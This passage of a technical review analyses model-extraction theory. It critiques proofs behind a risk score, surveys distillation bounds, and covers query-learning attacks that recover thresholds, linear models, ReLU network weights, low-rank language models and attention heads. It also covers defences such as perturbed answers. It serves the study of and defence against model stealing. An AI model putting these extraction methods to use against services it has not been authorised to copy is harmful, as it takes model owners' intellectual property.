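The factor ΔᵀΘ⁻¹Δ is supervision complexity with the victim's output changes as the targets. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call it model recovery complexity and use it as a risk score. A lower score means the victim is easier to copy. The victim's owner can calculate it without running an attack.

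The printed formula is missing a square root. Rademacher complexity grows with a function's norm, and ΔᵀΘ⁻¹Δ is the norm squared. The error comes from the many-class theorem of Harutyunyan and colleagues, although their two-class theorem includes the root. *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) repeats the error. Omitting the root only loosens the bound when the complexity is above 1, but makes it tighter than the proof allows when the complexity is below 1. All the scores reported for *MER-Inspector* are below 1. For a score of 0.0036, the correct factor would be at least 0.06. The extraction bound also omits the 1 that comes from rounding up, which would be by far the larger part at such low scores. A finer set of norm limits could shrink that part, but the proof doesn't use one. Neither error changes how the score ranks victims.

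The theorem is also too broad. It states the limit for every function the kernel can represent, but the argument covers only functions with a norm no larger than the trained copy's. A function with a larger norm could match the victim on all N inputs and differ from it almost everywhere else.

The assumption of a wide network also excludes some of the victims that Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested. Θ has one row for each pair of training input and class, so 50,000 images and ten classes give 500,000 rows. Its rank, the number of independent rows, can't exceed the number of parameters, which is 272,474 for their smallest victim. The full matrix for that victim therefore has no inverse, and the complexity is infinite. In practice they calculate the score from 400 images and raise the matrix's small eigenvalues to make it invertible, so the computed score is only loosely related to the theorem.

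### Queries that the victim was trained on

The distillation bound requires the teacher to be fixed before the inputs are drawn. In the attack that *MER-Inspector* assumes, the inputs came first and the owner then trained the victim on them. The victim may therefore behave differently on them than on other inputs.

In an extreme case, a victim answers "cat" to every image in its training set and "dog" to everything else. An attacker who queries only the training images receives "cat" every time. A copy that always answers "cat" has low complexity and fits these answers with a wide margin, so the formula predicts close agreement. But the two models disagree on almost every new image. If the attacker had drawn fresh images, the "dog" answers would have shown up immediately.

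The proof in *MER-Inspector*'s appendix doesn't address this. It takes a bound for N independent labelled examples and replaces the labels with the victim's answers. The bound assumes that one example's label doesn't depend on the other examples, but each of the victim's answers depends on all N inputs, because the victim was trained on them. The proof therefore doesn't establish the theorem for the attacker it describes.

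The bound does hold for an attacker who draws fresh inputs from the same distribution, once the square root and the rounding are restored. This attacker has less information, but the victim is fixed before the queries are chosen, as the original argument requires. To cover the stronger attacker, the bound would have to hold for every victim that the owner's training could have produced, which would add a term for the victim's flexibility and weaken the guarantee.

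### What the risk score measures

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also interpret their score geometrically, using a result from *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019). That paper studies a linear student that learns from a linear teacher by gradient descent. Each training step changes the student's weights only along the directions of the training inputs. A student that starts from zero therefore ends up with the teacher's weights projected onto the span of those inputs, which is the set of all their linear combinations.

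Suppose the victim's weights are (3, 4) and the attacker's only query is the input (1, 0). The answer depends only on the first weight, so a copy that starts with zero weights learns (3, 0). A second query that isn't a multiple of the first determines the second weight. With d features, d linearly independent queries recover the victim exactly. The equation-solving attack on logistic regression needs one more, for the constant. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) covers a student that starts from any weights. The student's final weights are its initial weights plus the projection of the gap between teacher and student onto the span of the queries, so the components outside that span don't change.

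In the straight-line approximation of a network, gradients take the place of inputs and the change in parameters takes the place of the weights. Let D be the victim's parameter change and P the projection onto the span of the gradients at the queried inputs. The copy's parameter change is then PD, and the risk score becomes

ΔᵀΘ⁻¹Δ = DᵀPD

The score DᵀPD is the squared length of PD. By Pythagoras, the score and the squared distance between copy and victim add up to the squared length of D, so for a given victim, a higher score means a closer copy. In the example with weights (3, 4), the squared length of D is 25. The query (1, 0) gives a score of 9 and a squared distance of 16, and the query (0, 1) gives a score of 16 and a squared distance of 9. Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead interpret the score as a distance between PD and D, so that a low score would mean a close copy.

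They found that images chosen for being especially easy or hard often gave lower scores than random images, and took this to explain why well-chosen queries help attackers. The linear theory reverses this explanation, because a lower score for the same victim means the queries have revealed less of it.

The theory also implies a stronger result for the attacker they assume, who starts from the same parameters as the victim and uses the same training inputs. If the owner trained the victim by plain gradient descent, Phuong and Lampert's argument applies to the victim as well, so its parameter change already lies within the span of the gradients and projecting it changes nothing. A copy that fits the victim's raw outputs on those inputs then recovers the victim completely, whatever its score. The score equals the squared length of D, which measures how far training moved the victim from its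 starting parameters.

So in the idealised setting from which the score is derived, there are no differences in risk for it to predict. Real copies do differ. In *MER-Inspector*'s tests, copies of CIFAR-10 image classifiers agreed with their victims on 72% to 90% of test images. Those differences must come from things the idealisation leaves out, such as limited width or incomplete training. The score may still be a useful predictor, but only experiments can show this.

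### Comparing two training processes

Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, treat training as a random process that produces a dataset and a model, without using kernels. They ask how different the student's process is from the teacher's. The teacher's process draws n real examples and trains the teacher on them. The student's process replaces the real labels with the teacher's answers to the same inputs and trains the student on the relabelled examples.

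Their bound is about generalisation gaps. The teacher's gap, gen_T, is its expected loss on new data minus its loss on the training data. The student's gap, gen_S, is its expected loss on new data with true labels minus its loss on the teacher's answers. The main result is

gen_S ≤ gen_T + σ√(2Kₙ)

The number Kₙ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student's process from the teacher's, a standard measure of how easily someone could tell the two apart from their results. It is zero if the processes are identical, and infinite if the student's process can produce a result that the teacher's never would. The number σ measures how much the teacher's gap varies between training runs. Li and He show that σ is small when training is stable, meaning that replacing one example barely changes the model's losses.

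Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and replacing one of the n examples changes no loss by more than 1/n. The formula then gives σ = 1.5/√n, which is 0.015 for 10,000 examples. If the teacher's gap is 0.10 and Kₙ is 1, the student's gap is at most 0.121. An attacker can measure the student's loss on the teacher's answers, and adding that loss to 0.121 gives an upper limit on the student's expected loss on the real task. The bound concerns accuracy and does not directly limit the student's disagreement with the teacher.

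Li and He split Kₙ into dataset shift and algorithm shift. Dataset shift is the difference between the real data and the data with the teacher's answers. Algorithm shift is the difference between the two learning algorithms, including any difference in architecture. Their framework correctly handles the dependence that undermines the proof in *MER-Inspector*, because it models the inputs, the teacher and the teacher's answers as one joint random process.

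They also prove a lower bound,

gen_S ≥ c · gen_T − Kₙ/η

Here η is positive, c is between 0 and 1, and the two must satisfy a condition on how the teacher's gap varies. Suitable values exist if the gap varies as the upper bound assumes and is positive on average. If σ√(2Kₙ) is also less than twice gen_T, the best choice of η turns the lower bound into gen_T − σ√(2Kₙ). The upper and lower bounds are then equally far from gen_T. In the example, the student's gap lies between 0.079 and 0.121. A student can have a much smaller gap than its teacher only if its training process differs substantially from the teacher's. Li and He list closing the distance between their bounds as future work.

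### Why Kₙ is hard to use for extraction

Kₙ is infinite in many ordinary attacks. A real label names one class, so a real dataset never contains a label such as "70% cat, 30% dog". If the attacker trains on soft labels, the student's process produces datasets that the teacher's never could, and the bound is vacuous. Training on only the victim's top answers can cause the same problem. If photographs of a certain kind always show cats and the victim labels some of them as dogs, an attacker who queries new photographs of that kind can collect an image-label pair that never occurs in real data.

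Differences in training can also make Kₙ infinite. Li and He assume that the teacher's training could produce any model that the student's training could produce from the same dataset. An attacker who uses a different architecture will usually break this assumption. In arguing that stable training keeps σ small, they also assume that the teacher's training is deterministic, with one possible model for each dataset. Together, the two assumptions require the student's training to produce that same model, so they fit only an attacker who repeats the victim's training procedure.

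Li and He's worked example avoids infinite values by adding random noise to the labels, the teacher and the student. The labels are numbers with Gaussian noise, the teacher is a linear model drawn at random around its best fit, and the student is a noisy version of the teacher compressed into fewer dimensions. Li and He bound Kₙ by a sum of terms for the teacher's prediction error, the information lost in compression, the mismatch between the two models' noise, and the teacher's random spread. An attacker could lose less information in compression by using a larger copy, but has no control over the teacher's error or spread.

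The squeezing term Kₙ grows in proportion to n, but σ shrinks as 1/√n, so the penalty σ√(2Kₙ) stays constant. Li and He conclude from this that the bound is not vacuous, but the constant can be too large for the bound to be useful. For example, if σ = 1.5/√n and Kₙ grows by 0.25 per example, the penalty is 1.06 for any number of examples, which is more than the largest possible loss.

Another theorem accounts for how flat the loss is around the teacher, meaning how little it rises under small perturbations of the teacher's parameters. If the loss is flatter there than in the worst case, the bound is tighter for small enough perturbations. The victim model's owner could test whether this condition holds, but an attacker with black-box access can't perturb the model's parameters.

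The framework also assumes that the teacher and the student learn from the same number of examples. In the ImageNet attack, the victim model had learned from thousands of times as many images as the attacker queried.

### Who can calculate the bounds

The quantities in these bounds are known to different parties:

| Quantity | Attacker | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's error | Only with true labels | Yes |
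| Copy's margin loss on the victim's answers | Yes | No |
| Supervision complexity of those answers | Yes | Only by guessing the copy's architecture and start |
| Model recovery complexity | Only with the victim's training inputs and starting parameters | Yes |
| Victim's generalisation gap, gen_T | No | Can estimate it |
| σ | No | Only with a proven limit on stability |
| Kₙ | No | No |

Only Harutyunyan and colleagues' bound gives a limit on disagreement that an ordinary attacker could calculate in full. But it is simpler to test the copy on answers held back from training. With 1,000 such answers to independent queries, the true disagreement is at most 4.8 percentage points above the measured one, with 99% confidence. This works however the attacker trained the copy. A bound would be more useful to the owner, who has to decide how many answers to sell before any copy exists, but the owner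 doesn't know the kernel needed to calculate it.

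## The view that choosing the queries makes it a different problem

All these bounds assume that the inputs are drawn at random from some distribution. That suits distillation, where the student usually learns from a transfer set fixed in advance. An attacker can instead study the answers received so far and send whichever input would reveal the most about the victim. For some victims, this cuts the number of queries needed from thousands to about ten. On this view, extraction belongs to query learning, the branch of learning theory in which the learner picks the inputs, and bounds for random examples apply only to attackers who don't use their ability to choose queries.

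### Finding a cut-off

Suppose the victim takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if it is at or above a secret cut-off. The attacker wants to estimate the cut-off to within 0.001, with 99% confidence.

With inputs drawn uniformly at random, the attacker can use the lowest input that got a "yes" as a guess for the cut-off. The guess is off by more than 0.001 only if no input landed in the stretch of length 0.001 just above the true cut-off. Each input misses that stretch with probability 0.999, so n inputs all miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 0.01 at about 4,600 inputs. Guessing halfway between the lowest "yes" and the highest "no" would take about half as many inputs.

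An attacker who chooses the inputs queries 0.5 first. A "yes" means the cut-off is in the lower half and a "no" means it is in the upper half, so the attacker next queries the middle of that half. Ten queries always narrow the cut-off to an interval of length 1/1,024. Locating it to within a millionth takes 20 chosen queries or about 4.6 million random ones.

*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses this example to show how much choosing the queries can reduce the number needed. For an error of ε, the number of random examples grows like 1/ε and the number of chosen ones like log(1/ε). A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a query that halves the interval always gets the full bit. Random queries get much less on average. After 1,000 of them, the cut-off lies in a gap about 0.002 wide, so only about one further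 random query in 500 lands where the attacker doesn't already know the answer.

### When choosing helps

Learning theorists distinguish learners by how much control they have over their inputs. A passive learner receives random inputs with their labels. A pool-based active learner chooses which inputs to have labelled from an unlabelled collection. A learner with membership queries can request a label for any input, including one it makes up. The name comes from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s, in which each answer shows whether the input is a member of a hidden set.

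For the cut-off, the attacker can draw a pool of 4,600 random inputs, which costs nothing if only answers cost money, then sort them and use binary search to find where the label changes from "no" to "yes". Thirteen queries are enough to determine all 4,600 labels. The random-example guarantee still applies in full, for any distribution, because the attacker drew the inputs independently before choosing which to query, and now knows all their labels.

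Other victims are harder to copy using only a pool. Suppose the victim draws a straight line across a plane and answers "yes" on one side, and the pool is 1,000 points on a circle. The line can separate any single point from the rest, in which case an attacker limited to the pool may have to query nearly all 1,000 points to find it. An attacker who can make up inputs can query points on a much wider circle instead. Nearly half of that circle lies on each side of the line, so the attacker soon finds a "yes" and a "no" and can then locate the line by repeated halving. Wang and Dughmi prove that made-up queries reduce the number of queries needed to the order of log(1/ε) for every such line and every distribution of inputs on a square.

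If the victim instead answers "yes" only inside a secret interval, even made-up queries don't help much. If the interval covers just one of 1,000 equally likely inputs, for example, each "no" rules out little more than the point queried. The attacker still needs on the order of 1/ε queries, however it chooses them.

In 2015, Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang showed that a single number, the star number, determines which classes allow the fast rate in pool-based learning. Nobody has found an equivalent for membership queries. Wang and Dughmi rule out one natural candidate, the number of chosen queries needed to confirm a correct guess. They give a class of functions, each made of four linear pieces, for which two queries are always enough to confirm a correct guess, but finding the right function takes a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε.

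### Turning learners into attacks

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) made the link to extraction explicit in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. They define an attack by the error it reaches, the number of queries it uses and its chance of success. They show that any algorithm that learns a class from queries it makes up itself is also an extraction attack on that class, with the same three numbers, because the attacker can run the algorithm and have the victim answer the queries.

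The observation is useful because researchers have been developing query-learning algorithms for decades. One learns a boolean decision tree with a number of queries polynomial in the number of input bits, the size of the tree and 1/ε. Another learns a halfspace, the linear yes-or-no classifier in d dimensions, to within distance ε of the true weights. It used about 2d · log(1/ε) queries in experiments, whereas learning from random examples takes on the order of d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor. Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimate that $0.09 worth of queries to Amazon, or 900 queries at the price they list, would extract most halfspaces.

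They also improved on an adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues against kernel support vector machines, classifiers that can draw curved boundaries. Their version repeatedly queries the point that is hardest for the current copy to classify, and was between 5 and 224 times more efficient. For decision trees, it did about as well as the earlier attack without the extra information that attack used.

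In these results, a halfspace algorithm that makes up its own inputs guarantees that the copy's weights are close to the victim's, which doesn't directly guarantee that the two agree on the inputs customers send. If the copy's cut-off is 0.001 away from the victim's and half of the customers' inputs fall in that gap, the copy gets half of all their inputs wrong. Wang and Dughmi point out that no learner can rule this out without samples from the distribution of those inputs or some prior knowledge of it, because all the inputs that matter might lie where nobody has queried.

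### Solving for the victim exactly

Yes-or-no answers only let the attacker approximate a cut-off or a line, but numerical answers can reveal a linear victim exactly, as in the equation-solving attack on logistic regression. If the victim computes a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ and returns 5 for the input (0, 0), 8 for (1, 0) and 3 for (0, 1), then a₀ is 5, a₁ is 3 and a₂ is −2. Unlike a generalisation bound, this guarantee needs no ε and no query distribution.

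However, choosing the inputs contributes little to this success, since random inputs normally work just as well. The attacker needs fewer queries because each answer is a precise number and the victim model is known to be linear.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a querier can learn from richer answers. Some services explain a decision with a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to the input that would have reversed it. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and savings, refuses someone at (1, 1), and reports that (4, 5) is the nearest point it would accept. If the lender uses straight-line distance and the boundary is straight, the step from (1, 1) to (4, 5) meets the boundary at a right angle. That step is (3, 4), so the boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 32. One counterfactual determines the whole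 boundary, however many features there are, and an ordinary query shows which decision applies on each side.

Now suppose the lender measures distance by adding up the changes to each feature instead. Raising savings alone reaches the same boundary with the smallest total change, so the counterfactual is (1, 7.25). It gives one point on the boundary and shows that savings carry more weight than income, but it doesn't give the ratio between them. Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual is enough whenever the distance measure is differentiable away from zero. For measures with corners, such as the sum of changes or the largest single change, they need p + 1 counterfactuals for p features.

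The difference comes from how many useful numbers each answer contains. A boundary in p dimensions has p unknowns. The first lender's answer supplies p useful numbers, while the second lender's supplies only one, because the other p − 1 repeat the input. If the counterfactuals must still hold after small changes to the input, the requirement in the second case rises to p + 1 counterfactuals and p + 1 ordinary queries, provided the attacker knows how large those changes may be. These counts assume that the service computes the true nearest point.

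Attackers can also skip queries whose answers they could work out. If a linear victim model returns "yes" at A and "no" at B, it must return "no" at every point beyond B on the line from A through B. Otto and colleagues give a linear program that tests whether earlier answers already determine the answer for a new input.

### Recovering a network's weights

Jagielski and colleagues argue that functional equivalence for neural networks requires an attack of this kind, because training a copy won't achieve it. They rely partly on a theorem that random networks become exponentially harder to learn as they get deeper, for any algorithm that can access its data only through noisy averages, and they include gradient descent in this class. Trained networks could be easier to learn than random ones, so Jagielski and colleagues also cite their clothing experiment, in which agreement fell from about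 93% on test images to about 60% on uniformly random inputs. The experiment covers one training procedure on one dataset, so it makes exact agreement look very unlikely but doesn't prove it impossible. An attacker who did achieve it might not be able to tell, since checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known.

The direct attack recovers the network's weights without training a model. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises linearly. The network's output is therefore piecewise linear, with a crease wherever a unit switches on. By comparing the slopes on the two sides of a crease, the attacker can find that unit's weights, up to a scale that doesn't affect the output and a sign that a later step determines. Once the attacker knows all the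 hidden units, they can find the output layer by solving a set of linear equations.

The recovered copies of digit classifiers with up to 50,000 parameters matched their victims on all 10,000 test images, and at 100,000 parameters they differed on two. Extraction took about 12 queries per parameter at every size tested. By contrast, the earlier counting bound for random examples gives about 887 queries per parameter for 5% disagreement, though a real copier may need far fewer.

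The attack requires a victim model that returns raw logits with 64-bit precision and has fewer hidden units than input features. In deeper networks, the attacker can't easily tell which layer a crease belongs to and has only indirect control over what reaches the later layers. Small numerical errors in the first layer also grow in each later layer. Jagielski and colleagues list these as unsolved obstacles.

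### Provable results for language models

Query learning has also produced guarantees for simplified language models. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, assume that the attacker can submit the beginning of a text and receive a continuation sampled from the model. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over texts of T symbols from an alphabet of O symbols.

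The structure they require is low rank. A language model can be written as a table with a column for every possible beginning of a text, a row for every possible continuation, and in each cell the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The model has rank S if every column is a weighted sum of the same S columns. S numbers are then enough to record everything the model carries forward from the text so far. Hidden Markov models, early language models that move between S hidden states and emit a symbol from each, all have this property.

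For any such model, Liu and Moitra's algorithm builds a copy whose total variation distance from the victim is at most η, with probability at least 1 − η. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two models give to the same set of texts. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. The algorithm finds a small set of beginnings that can represent all the others and stores how to convert between them as each symbol arrives. Errors in these conversions would multiply along the text, so the copy corrects itself after every symbol by solving a small optimisation problem.

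Choosing the queries can also save computing time, which the cut-off example doesn't show and a bound on the number of examples doesn't measure. Hidden Markov models, for example, can encode noisy parities. In a noisy parity there is a secret set of positions in a string of bits, the answer is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in those positions, and random errors flip some answers. With 100 positions and one answer in ten wrong, fewer than 1,000 random strings are enough to identify the set under the agnostic bound for finite classes, but researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can use them to find it among the 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. An attacker who picks the strings can set one bit to 1 and the rest to 0, repeat the query until the errors average out, and learn whether that position is in the set.

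Real language models aren't guaranteed to have low rank, so *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) instead assumes a property that researchers have measured in them. The table contains logits instead of probabilities, with a row for each beginning, and a table of rank d only has to match it closely on average. The attacker can submit any sequence of tokens, the word fragments that such models process, and receives a logit for every possible next token. A service that returns only the few most likely tokens gives the attacker less information. The algorithm's query count and running time are polynomial in the relevant quantities. The copy's total variation distance from the original model is polynomial in the table's approximation error, the rank, the number of tokens in the vocabulary and the text length.

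Their algorithm depends on adapting its queries to earlier answers. It represents each beginning by its logits on a short list of test continuations, then samples texts to check whether the list is good enough. When a check fails, the algorithm adds the continuation that exposed the failure to the list and restarts. Each addition reveals a new direction in a space of d dimensions, so this can happen only d times per position in the text, up to logarithmic factors.

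Golowich and colleagues call this the first such guarantee for a model that plausibly captures modern language models, but their measurements do not meet the theorem's requirements. The theorem requires the approximation error to fall like 1/d^C, where d is the rank and C is a sufficiently large constant. In a test on OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, the error fell like 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes 1,024 times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm did copy a very small story-writing model well enough to produce readable sentences, though not all of them made sense (in one, a bear "soundly looked down the newspaper").

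A third result concerns one component of a modern language model. An attention head takes a sequence of vectors x₁ to x_N and returns a weighted average, where the weights depend on how each vector relates to the last one. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, study a head with a single numerical output,

f(X) = Σᵢ αᵢ (xᵢ · v)

where the αᵢ are the softmax of the scores xᵢᵀWx_N. The unknowns are the d entries of the vector v and the d² entries of the matrix W. The attacker can submit any sequence of real vectors and sees the exact output.

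They prove that d + d² queries recover both v and W exactly, as long as v isn't zero. A sequence of length one has only one possible weight, so its output depends on v alone. With two vectors, the attacker can invert the softmax, so each answer gives a linear equation in W. This is equation solving again, with about one query per unknown. If W has rank r, the number of queries falls to the order of rd. For a width of 4,096 and a rank of 128, which are typical of real models, rd is about 524,000 and d² is about 16.8 million.

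Approximate answers still give approximate parameters if the entries of v and W are bounded and no non-zero entry of v is too close to zero, though the permitted error in each answer shrinks in proportion to 1/d. Under stronger assumptions, the sign of the output is enough. But a language-model service accepts tokens rather than arbitrary vectors, and each attention head in its model is one of many. With several heads, different parameters can produce exactly the same function, so no number of queries can identify them. It may still be possible to copy the function itself, a problem that Bhattamishra and colleagues leave open.

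### Where the advantage runs out

Choosing the inputs doesn't neatly separate attackers from distillers, because a developer with permission can also query the teacher however they like. Liu and Moitra, and Golowich and colleagues, both offer distillation as a use for their algorithms. The mathematical distinction is between random and chosen inputs, and an attacker or a distiller may use either.

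For some classes, choosing the queries doesn't help. Bhattamishra and colleagues mention singletons, functions that answer "yes" to exactly one input. With 20-bit inputs, each "no" eliminates one candidate out of 1,048,576, so an exact copy can take about a million queries. A copy that always answers "no" needs no queries and is wrong on only one string. Clever queries are therefore unnecessary for an attacker who wants high fidelity on random strings, and almost useless for one who wants functional equivalence.

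The guarantees that give large savings require the attacker to know that the victim is linear, has one hidden layer or has low rank, and most of the exact results also need precise numerical answers. Neither condition holds in attacks on deep image classifiers. The batch-by-batch loop of Liang and colleagues still trains the copy by gradient descent, as in ordinary distillation. Its queries aren't random examples, so the random-example bounds don't cover it, and its victim doesn't meet the assumptions of the query-learning theorems.

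It is also doubtful whether adaptive queries help much in such attacks. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that if extraction and active learning are the same problem, an attack that copies a network with one or two thousand queries should also let active learners train one with the same number of labels, yet the active-learning literature reports less impressive results. The paper concludes that the apparent efficiency of extraction comes mostly from the data the attacker starts with. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a victim model that returns probabilities gives more information per answer than a human who supplies one label.

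Jagielski and colleagues' results support the paper's explanation. Using 4,000 queries and ordinary training, they copied a classifier of small colour photographs with 86.5% accuracy. When they also trained on photographs that the victim had never labelled, they reached 88.0% with only 250 queries, a sixteenth as many, and they didn't choose those queries adaptively.

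## The view that the owner's control of the answers decides the outcome

The victim's owner chooses the answers to the inputs a query learner selects, and can base each answer on everything that customer has asked so far. A patient's test result, by contrast, doesn't change because a researcher has already collected a thousand others. On this view, extraction is a contest between two parties, and a bound that treats the victim as a passive source of labels leaves out the owner's choices.

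### The contest in statistical terms

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) describe this contest in a framework they call "model privacy". The attacker has a query strategy, a learning algorithm and possibly side information, such as the victim's architecture or some data of their own. The attacker can send the queries in one batch or one at a time. The owner has a defence mechanism, which adds a perturbation eᵢ to the victim's true answer f*(Xᵢ), so that the attacker receives

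Ỹᵢ = f*(Xᵢ) + eᵢ

The owner can calculate eᵢ from all the queries received so far, or from the whole batch if the attacker sends one.

A service that returned pure noise would be impossible to copy, but it would also be useless to customers. Wang and colleagues therefore compare only defences with the same utility loss U, which they define as the average loss between true and perturbed answers on an honest customer's queries. Most of their theorems use the squared difference as the loss, so U = 0.01 means that answers are typically off by 0.1.

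They measure a defence by its privacy level:

privacy level = min over attacks of (max over victims of the copy's expected error)

The attacker picks the best attack from a given collection, and the victim is the function in a given class that this attack copies worst. A higher error in the resulting copy is better for the owner.

This guarantees only that every attack has trouble with some victim in the class, which may not be the owner's. Suppose a victim returns the same number for every input, and the owner adds independent noise to each answer with U = 0.01. An attacker who averages 10,000 answers gets a squared error of about 0.000001, a thousandth of the privacy level calculated below for the same noise.

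### Exact answers and natural data

An undefended victim model is a better source of data than nature because its answers normally contain no random noise. Ten exact answers are enough to find the ten weights of a linear victim, as in the equation-solving attack. If the answers contained independent noise with a variance of 1, the mean squared error of linear regression on n examples would be roughly 10/n, so reaching an error of 0.001 would take about 10,000 examples.

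The gap is also large for a nearest-neighbour copy, which predicts the answer for a new input by averaging the answers to the k closest queries. Suppose each input has two features between 0 and 1, and the victim's output changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. With n queries spread over this square, the closest one to a new input is about 1/√n away, so using its exact answer as the prediction gives an error of about 1/√n and a squared error of about 1/n.

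With noisy data, the copy has to average several neighbours. Averaging k neighbours cuts the noise variance from σ² to σ²/k, but they lie up to about √(k/n) away, which adds a squared error of about k/n. The total squared error is smallest when k = σ√n, where it is about σ/√n. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.01 therefore takes about 100 exact answers, or 10,000 natural examples with a noise variance of 1.

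This ratio of costs gives the attacker a reason to copy a model instead of collecting data. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hate-speech detector trained on about 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments. If a human label and a query each cost one cent, the training labels cost over $1,000. An attacker reached 90% of the detector's performance for about $10, or about $50 when querying with comments from a different dataset. Part of that saving probably comes from the pretrained language model inside the copy, which would also reduce the number of human labels needed.

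### What a perturbation buys

Wang and colleagues' first theorem gives the privacy level of three defences against a nearest-neighbour attacker who sends random queries. With d input features, the error scales as n^(−2α/d) without a defence and as (U/n)^(2α/(d+2α)) with independent noise. A constant shift, which adds the same amount to every answer, gives an error that scales as U. The number α describes the victim's smoothness and is 1 in the example above. For d = 2, n = 10,000 and U = 0.01, ignoring constants:

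| Defence | Scale of the copy's error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/n | 0.0001 |
| Independent noise | √(U/n) | 0.001 |
| Constant shift | U | 0.01 |

With independent noise, the attacker averages about ten neighbours and most of the noise cancels. A constant shift makes all ten neighbours wrong by the same 0.1, so averaging doesn't reduce the error. The theorem also shows that no defence with the same utility loss can beat the constant shift against this attacker by more than a constant factor.

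However, the copy's error of 0.01 is the same error that customers already receive from the original. An attacker who wants to sell a rival service can therefore match the original's accuracy. The error also doesn't matter to an attacker who only needs to rank inputs, because adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change the order.

An attacker with side information can correct for the shift. Suppose the attacker has 100 true labels with a noise variance of 0.01. The average difference between the copy's predictions and these labels estimates the shift with a squared error of about 0.01/100 = 0.0001. Subtracting this estimate from the predictions brings the copy's error back to the scale it would have had without a defence. The framework includes side information among the attacker's resources, but the attacker in the theorem has no labelled data.

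### Noise designed for one learning algorithm

An owner who knows how the attacker learns can do more damage for the same utility loss. Wang and colleagues consider a victim that is a polynomial in a single input. The attacker fits polynomials of increasing order and keeps the one that minimises the average squared error plus a penalty for each extra order. Without a defence, this attacker recovers the victim exactly from a finite number of queries. Adding independent noise to the answers leaves an error on the scale of U/n, while shifting them all by a constant leaves an error of U.

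Their defence, Order Disguise, makes the victim look like a polynomial of a much higher order k. Once the owner has the whole batch of queries, it lists xᵏ for each query, then makes a second list of what remains of each xᵏ after subtracting the best fit using lower powers of x. The owner scales both lists to the same magnitude, adds them together and scales the sum to the permitted utility loss. No lower-order polynomial can fit the leftover part, so the attacker's scoring rule selects order k. The xᵏ part then makes the selected polynomial a poor copy.

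All n perturbed answers lie on one polynomial of order k. If the attacker trains on some of them and tests the copy on the rest, the copy predicts the held-back answers perfectly even though it differs from the victim. The held-back test described earlier and the bounds for random examples both require the answers to be independent, so that a mistake in one part of the sample doesn't recur in the rest. Order Disguise breaks this assumption because it calculates every error from the full set of queries. Wang and colleagues say the main difference between their problem and standard learning theory is that the owner can make errors depend on each other.

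They prove that the copy's error is at least on the scale of k^γ · U, where γ depends on the distribution of inputs. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, γ can be 2 and k can be 4 ln n, so the copy's error grows without limit relative to the customers' loss.

But the extra error comes from inputs that hardly anyone sends. The theorem requires a region where xᵏ is enormous but probably none of the n queries will land. For normally distributed inputs and 10,000 queries, k is about 37, and inputs about 8.6 standard deviations from the mean contribute most of the average of x⁷⁴. The theorem assumes that customers' queries follow the same distribution as the attacker's, so customers would practically never send such inputs either. On the queried inputs, the copy's mean squared error is exactly U.

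The guarantee also depends on the attacker's learning algorithm. An attacker who knows the victim is quadratic can restrict the fit to quadratics. The leftover part then has no effect on the fit, and the copy's error on the queried inputs can't exceed U. An attacker can also prevent the owner from seeing the full batch in advance by requiring each answer before sending the next query. Wang and colleagues leave optimal defences against such sequential attackers as an open problem.

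In simulations with the victim (2x − 1)² and U = 0.25, the attacker copied the undefended model perfectly with 20 queries. Independent noise barely hindered the attack, and Order Disguise was the only defence that made the copy's error larger than U. The perturbations were large, though: their average squared size was about the same as that of the victim's true answers. Wang and colleagues also designed a similar defence for linear victims that ignore many of their input features. It leads the attacker to build the copy on those ignored features.

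### An attacker whose method is unknown

Wang and colleagues also prove results for attackers who may use any learning algorithm. When the victim is a smooth numerical function, independent noise causes the same scale of error as it does against nearest-neighbour attackers, provided the noise isn't too small. No choice of queries reduces the error below this scale, so the large savings from adaptive queries in the previous section aren't available against these victims. If the noise variance is below about n^(−2α/d), the guaranteed error is no higher than without a defence.

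Correlated noise can do better. Suppose the correlation between the perturbations of two answers that are m queries apart falls as 1/m^γ, where γ is now a number between 0 and 1. The error scale against any attacker is then

(σ²/n)^(2α/(2α+d)) + σ²/n^γ

Averaging over the whole sample doesn't remove the second term, but that term adds much error only when the noise resembles a constant shift. In the example with d = 2, n = 10,000 and σ² = 0.01, a γ of 0.5 raises the error only from 0.001 to 0.0011. A γ of 0.1 raises it to about 0.005, but then even answers 1,000 queries apart have a correlation of about 0.5.

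The owner also has more control over the noise when the attacker sends queries in a batch, because the owner can sort them and give neighbouring inputs similar errors, which are the hardest to average out. If the attacker insists on immediate answers, the owner can only correlate errors in the order the attacker chooses to send the queries.

For binary linear classifiers that return only a label, flipping labels independently hardly helps the owner. As long as the owner flips fewer than half the labels, the share of inputs on which the copy disagrees with the victim still falls as 1/n. If the owner moves the decision boundary instead, a disagreement on the scale of U remains.

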